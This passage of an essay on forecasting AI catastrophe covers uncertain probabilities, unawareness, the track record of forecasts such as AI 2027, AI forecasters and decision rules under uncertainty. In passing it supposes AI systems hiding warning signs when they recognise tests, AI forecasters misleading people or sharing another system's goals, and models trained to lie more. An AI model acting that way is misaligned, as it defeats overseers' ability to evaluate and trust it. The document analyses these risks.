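The probabilities of the six premises may themselves be uncertain. Suppose the true probability of each is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.95, so that each averages 0.6. The conclusion's average probability is still about 5%, but its true probability is 1.3% or less in about two thirds of the 64 combinations, and 74% in one. Bates makes this point in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* about a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, and warns that "means are misleading" here. The average is still the right number to use for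 a single bet, but the spread shows how much someone could gain by first finding out which combination is true.

### Ranges, and possibilities nobody has conceived

A forecaster with no good reason to choose 1% over 5% can state a range instead. Under the strictest rule for acting on a range, she prefers one option to another only if it does better at every probability in the range.

Whether a range is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. A risk researcher writing on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, recommends first working out the probability at which the decision would change, then asking whether the risk is above or below it. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a disaster that does 100 units of damage. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 2%. The superforecasters' median is 0.38% and the AI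 experts' is 3%, so a range covering both doesn't settle whether to buy it. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the safeguard is worth buying on either group's median.

A forecaster's ranges get much wider if she allows for outcomes she hasn't thought of. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) calls this problem unawareness, which covers both outcomes people can describe only vaguely and outcomes that haven't occurred to them at all. Suppose the outcomes she can list, weighted by their probabilities, give one policy an advantage of 4 units over another. She reserves a 10% probability for "something else", which could favour either policy by up to 100 units. That adds anything from −10 to +10, so the policy's total expected advantage lies between −6 and +14, and she can no longer tell which policy is better.

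DiGiovanni concludes that nobody can justify preferring one action to another by its effects on everyone, everywhere, for all time. He doesn't extend this to everyday decisions, because people can trust their judgement where they understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. Shipping meets these conditions far better than superintelligence does. He also rejects the conclusion that nothing matters, since honesty and compassion can still guide people who can't add up all the consequences.

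One reply is that the unknown outcomes should cancel out, because we have no idea which policy they favour. DiGiovanni answers that each newly discovered outcome tells us something about those still undiscovered, so we have no reason to expect an exact balance. This seems right, but even if the outcomes don't balance exactly, a forecaster may have no better guess than zero for their net effect.

The more serious objection is that people can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. DiGiovanni accepts this but denies that it gives them a *reason* to prefer one option. In the comments on *Cluelessness*, a reader argued that DiGiovanni's conclusion makes no practical difference, because if it is right, no other action is better than the one you had in mind, and if it is wrong, that action is still your best choice. Another reader answered that it makes little sense to insist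 on a plan after losing the reasons for it.

*A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* argues that no rule for making such decisions can have all of a short list of properties that look like common sense. *A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that people can decide anyway, and defends a preference for simplicity. A government cannot easily escape the objection, because any policy it adopts will treat some possibilities as more important than others. DiGiovanni's argument is still a good reason to distrust any forecast that leaves no room for "something else".

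### How have forecasts of AI turned out?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The arrival date was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect this similarity, because experts predict well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict the arrival of AI can do neither.

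Later forecasters have made more claims that others can check. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander (the blogger who answered Cowen) and colleagues, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent. The team wrote that "much of this is guesswork" and gave the story two endings, one hopeful and one disastrous. On their website, in a passage reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *AI 2027*, they called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, one of the team explained that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out the details gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

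Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which their AI Futures Project published in February 2026. They estimated that the things they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
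| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on some debatable choices, such as averaging by category because almost half of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

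Revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company earning $55 billion a year by 2026. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual revenue was near $70 billion.

Kokotajlo had also published a forecast in 2021 of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists some misses. The forecast had America restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but this happened in late 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda it expected never came. Alexander, who wrote the post, was not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the dates.

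Other forecasters have erred in both directions. In a survey about 2025, participants expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting on benchmarks shouldn't change forecasters' views much as a group. *2025 in AI predictions* describes some individual predictions that failed. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year, and none did.

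One wrong number can make a careful model's forecast badly wrong. In her 2020 forecast of AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra assumed that better algorithms would increase what a given amount of computing power could do by about 30% a year. According to a review by Alexander, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the true figure was 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies what that amount can do by 3.7, and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of an easy task, and had said she was least certain about this part of the model.

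Groups of forecasters still disagree by about 15 years on when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was October 2032. Some of the gap comes from the institute's stricter definition, which requires AGI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

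These forecasts all concern how fast AI will improve and who will pay for it, not what a superintelligence would decide to do. Someone could correctly predict every test score up to 2030 and still have no track record of predicting such decisions. Similarly, the reader who commented on the *AI 2027* grades said that nobody can yet grade the scenario's claims about whether its AIs were aligned.

### Could AI forecasters do better?

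AI systems have begun to compete with good human forecasters on ordinary questions. A system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth in a Metaculus contest in the summer of 2025. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on its ForecastBench test and the best language model had 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. If the trend continued, the models would match the superforecasters around November 2026. Those figures are a year old, and the models have improved a lot since.

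Most questions in forecasting contests have answers within months, and forecasters can do well by finding similar past events and reading the news. Neither method helps much with the first superintelligence, so winning such a contest would be weak evidence that someone can predict what a superintelligence will do.

AI forecasters could help more by narrowing the gap in ability. The copying argument applies to any forecaster less capable than the agent, but an AI one generation behind a new system would be much less outmatched than a person. Each generation could predict the next, though errors would build up. If each forecast were 90% reliable and the errors independent, ten in a row would all be right only about 35% of the time. People would also have to trust the forecaster, which might share the new system's goals or gain from misleading them. Wijk and colleagues already had this worry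 when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack it had taken part in.

DiGiovanni suggests a test that would suit both human and AI forecasters. Researchers could compare forecasting methods in fields where people have often discovered that they had missed something decisive, and see which methods still work as such discoveries become more common.

### Forecasts that suit the problem

**Conditional forecasts** have the form "if A happens, B will follow". Armstrong and Sotala count them as proper predictions, along with statements of what can't happen. A forecaster might say that if a company trains a model on certain examples, the model will lie more often. She doesn't need to know whether or when anyone will do this. Researchers can test the claim on weaker models now, as Chen and colleagues did.

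Setting bounds requires even less knowledge of the agent. Bounds are the only forecasts here that we can reasonably be nearly certain of, though most rule out things that few people feared.

Scenario exercises are useful for exposing problems rather than for predicting events. If a story has 20 details and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has only a 12% chance of coming true. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and respond to events. Players might discover that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, which is worth knowing even if events take another course.

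Warning signs are useful if people choose them in advance. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and expects a certain sign in 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. If the sign appears, the chance of danger rises to 31%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 3%. If she chose the sign after seeing how the system behaved, she could find one to support whatever she already believed. But a system that recognises tests might hide the sign. If dangerous systems showed it only as often as safe ones, her estimate would stay at 10% whether or not it appeared.

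Lifland and Kokotajlo have named the measures they will watch, including how much AI speeds up AI research and how long a coding task it can complete. They doubt that these measures will be enough to tell, by the end of 2026, whether the jump to superintelligence will begin in 2027. A government could still use such measures if it decided beforehand what it would do at each level.

People can also look for a choice that works tolerably well in many futures. The costs in this table are invented.

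| Choice | Cost if no disaster was coming | Cost if one was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Add safeguards | 5 | 400 |
| Halt development | 50 | 100 |

Safeguards have the lowest expected loss if the chance of disaster is between about 0.8% and 13%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 12% can therefore support the same policy. A superforecaster who holds the median estimate of 0.38% would carry on without safeguards.

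Some people prefer to avoid probabilities altogether. One popular rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the future that happens. The maximum regret is 900 for carrying on, 300 for safeguards and 50 for halting, so the rule selects halting. Following it leads to the same choice as believing the chance of disaster is above 13%, even though the rule doesn't use probabilities.

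The losses in the table are also forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the danger, so they would put a number higher than 100 in the bottom right-hand cell. If that number were 400 or more, halting would be no better than safeguards, however likely the disaster.
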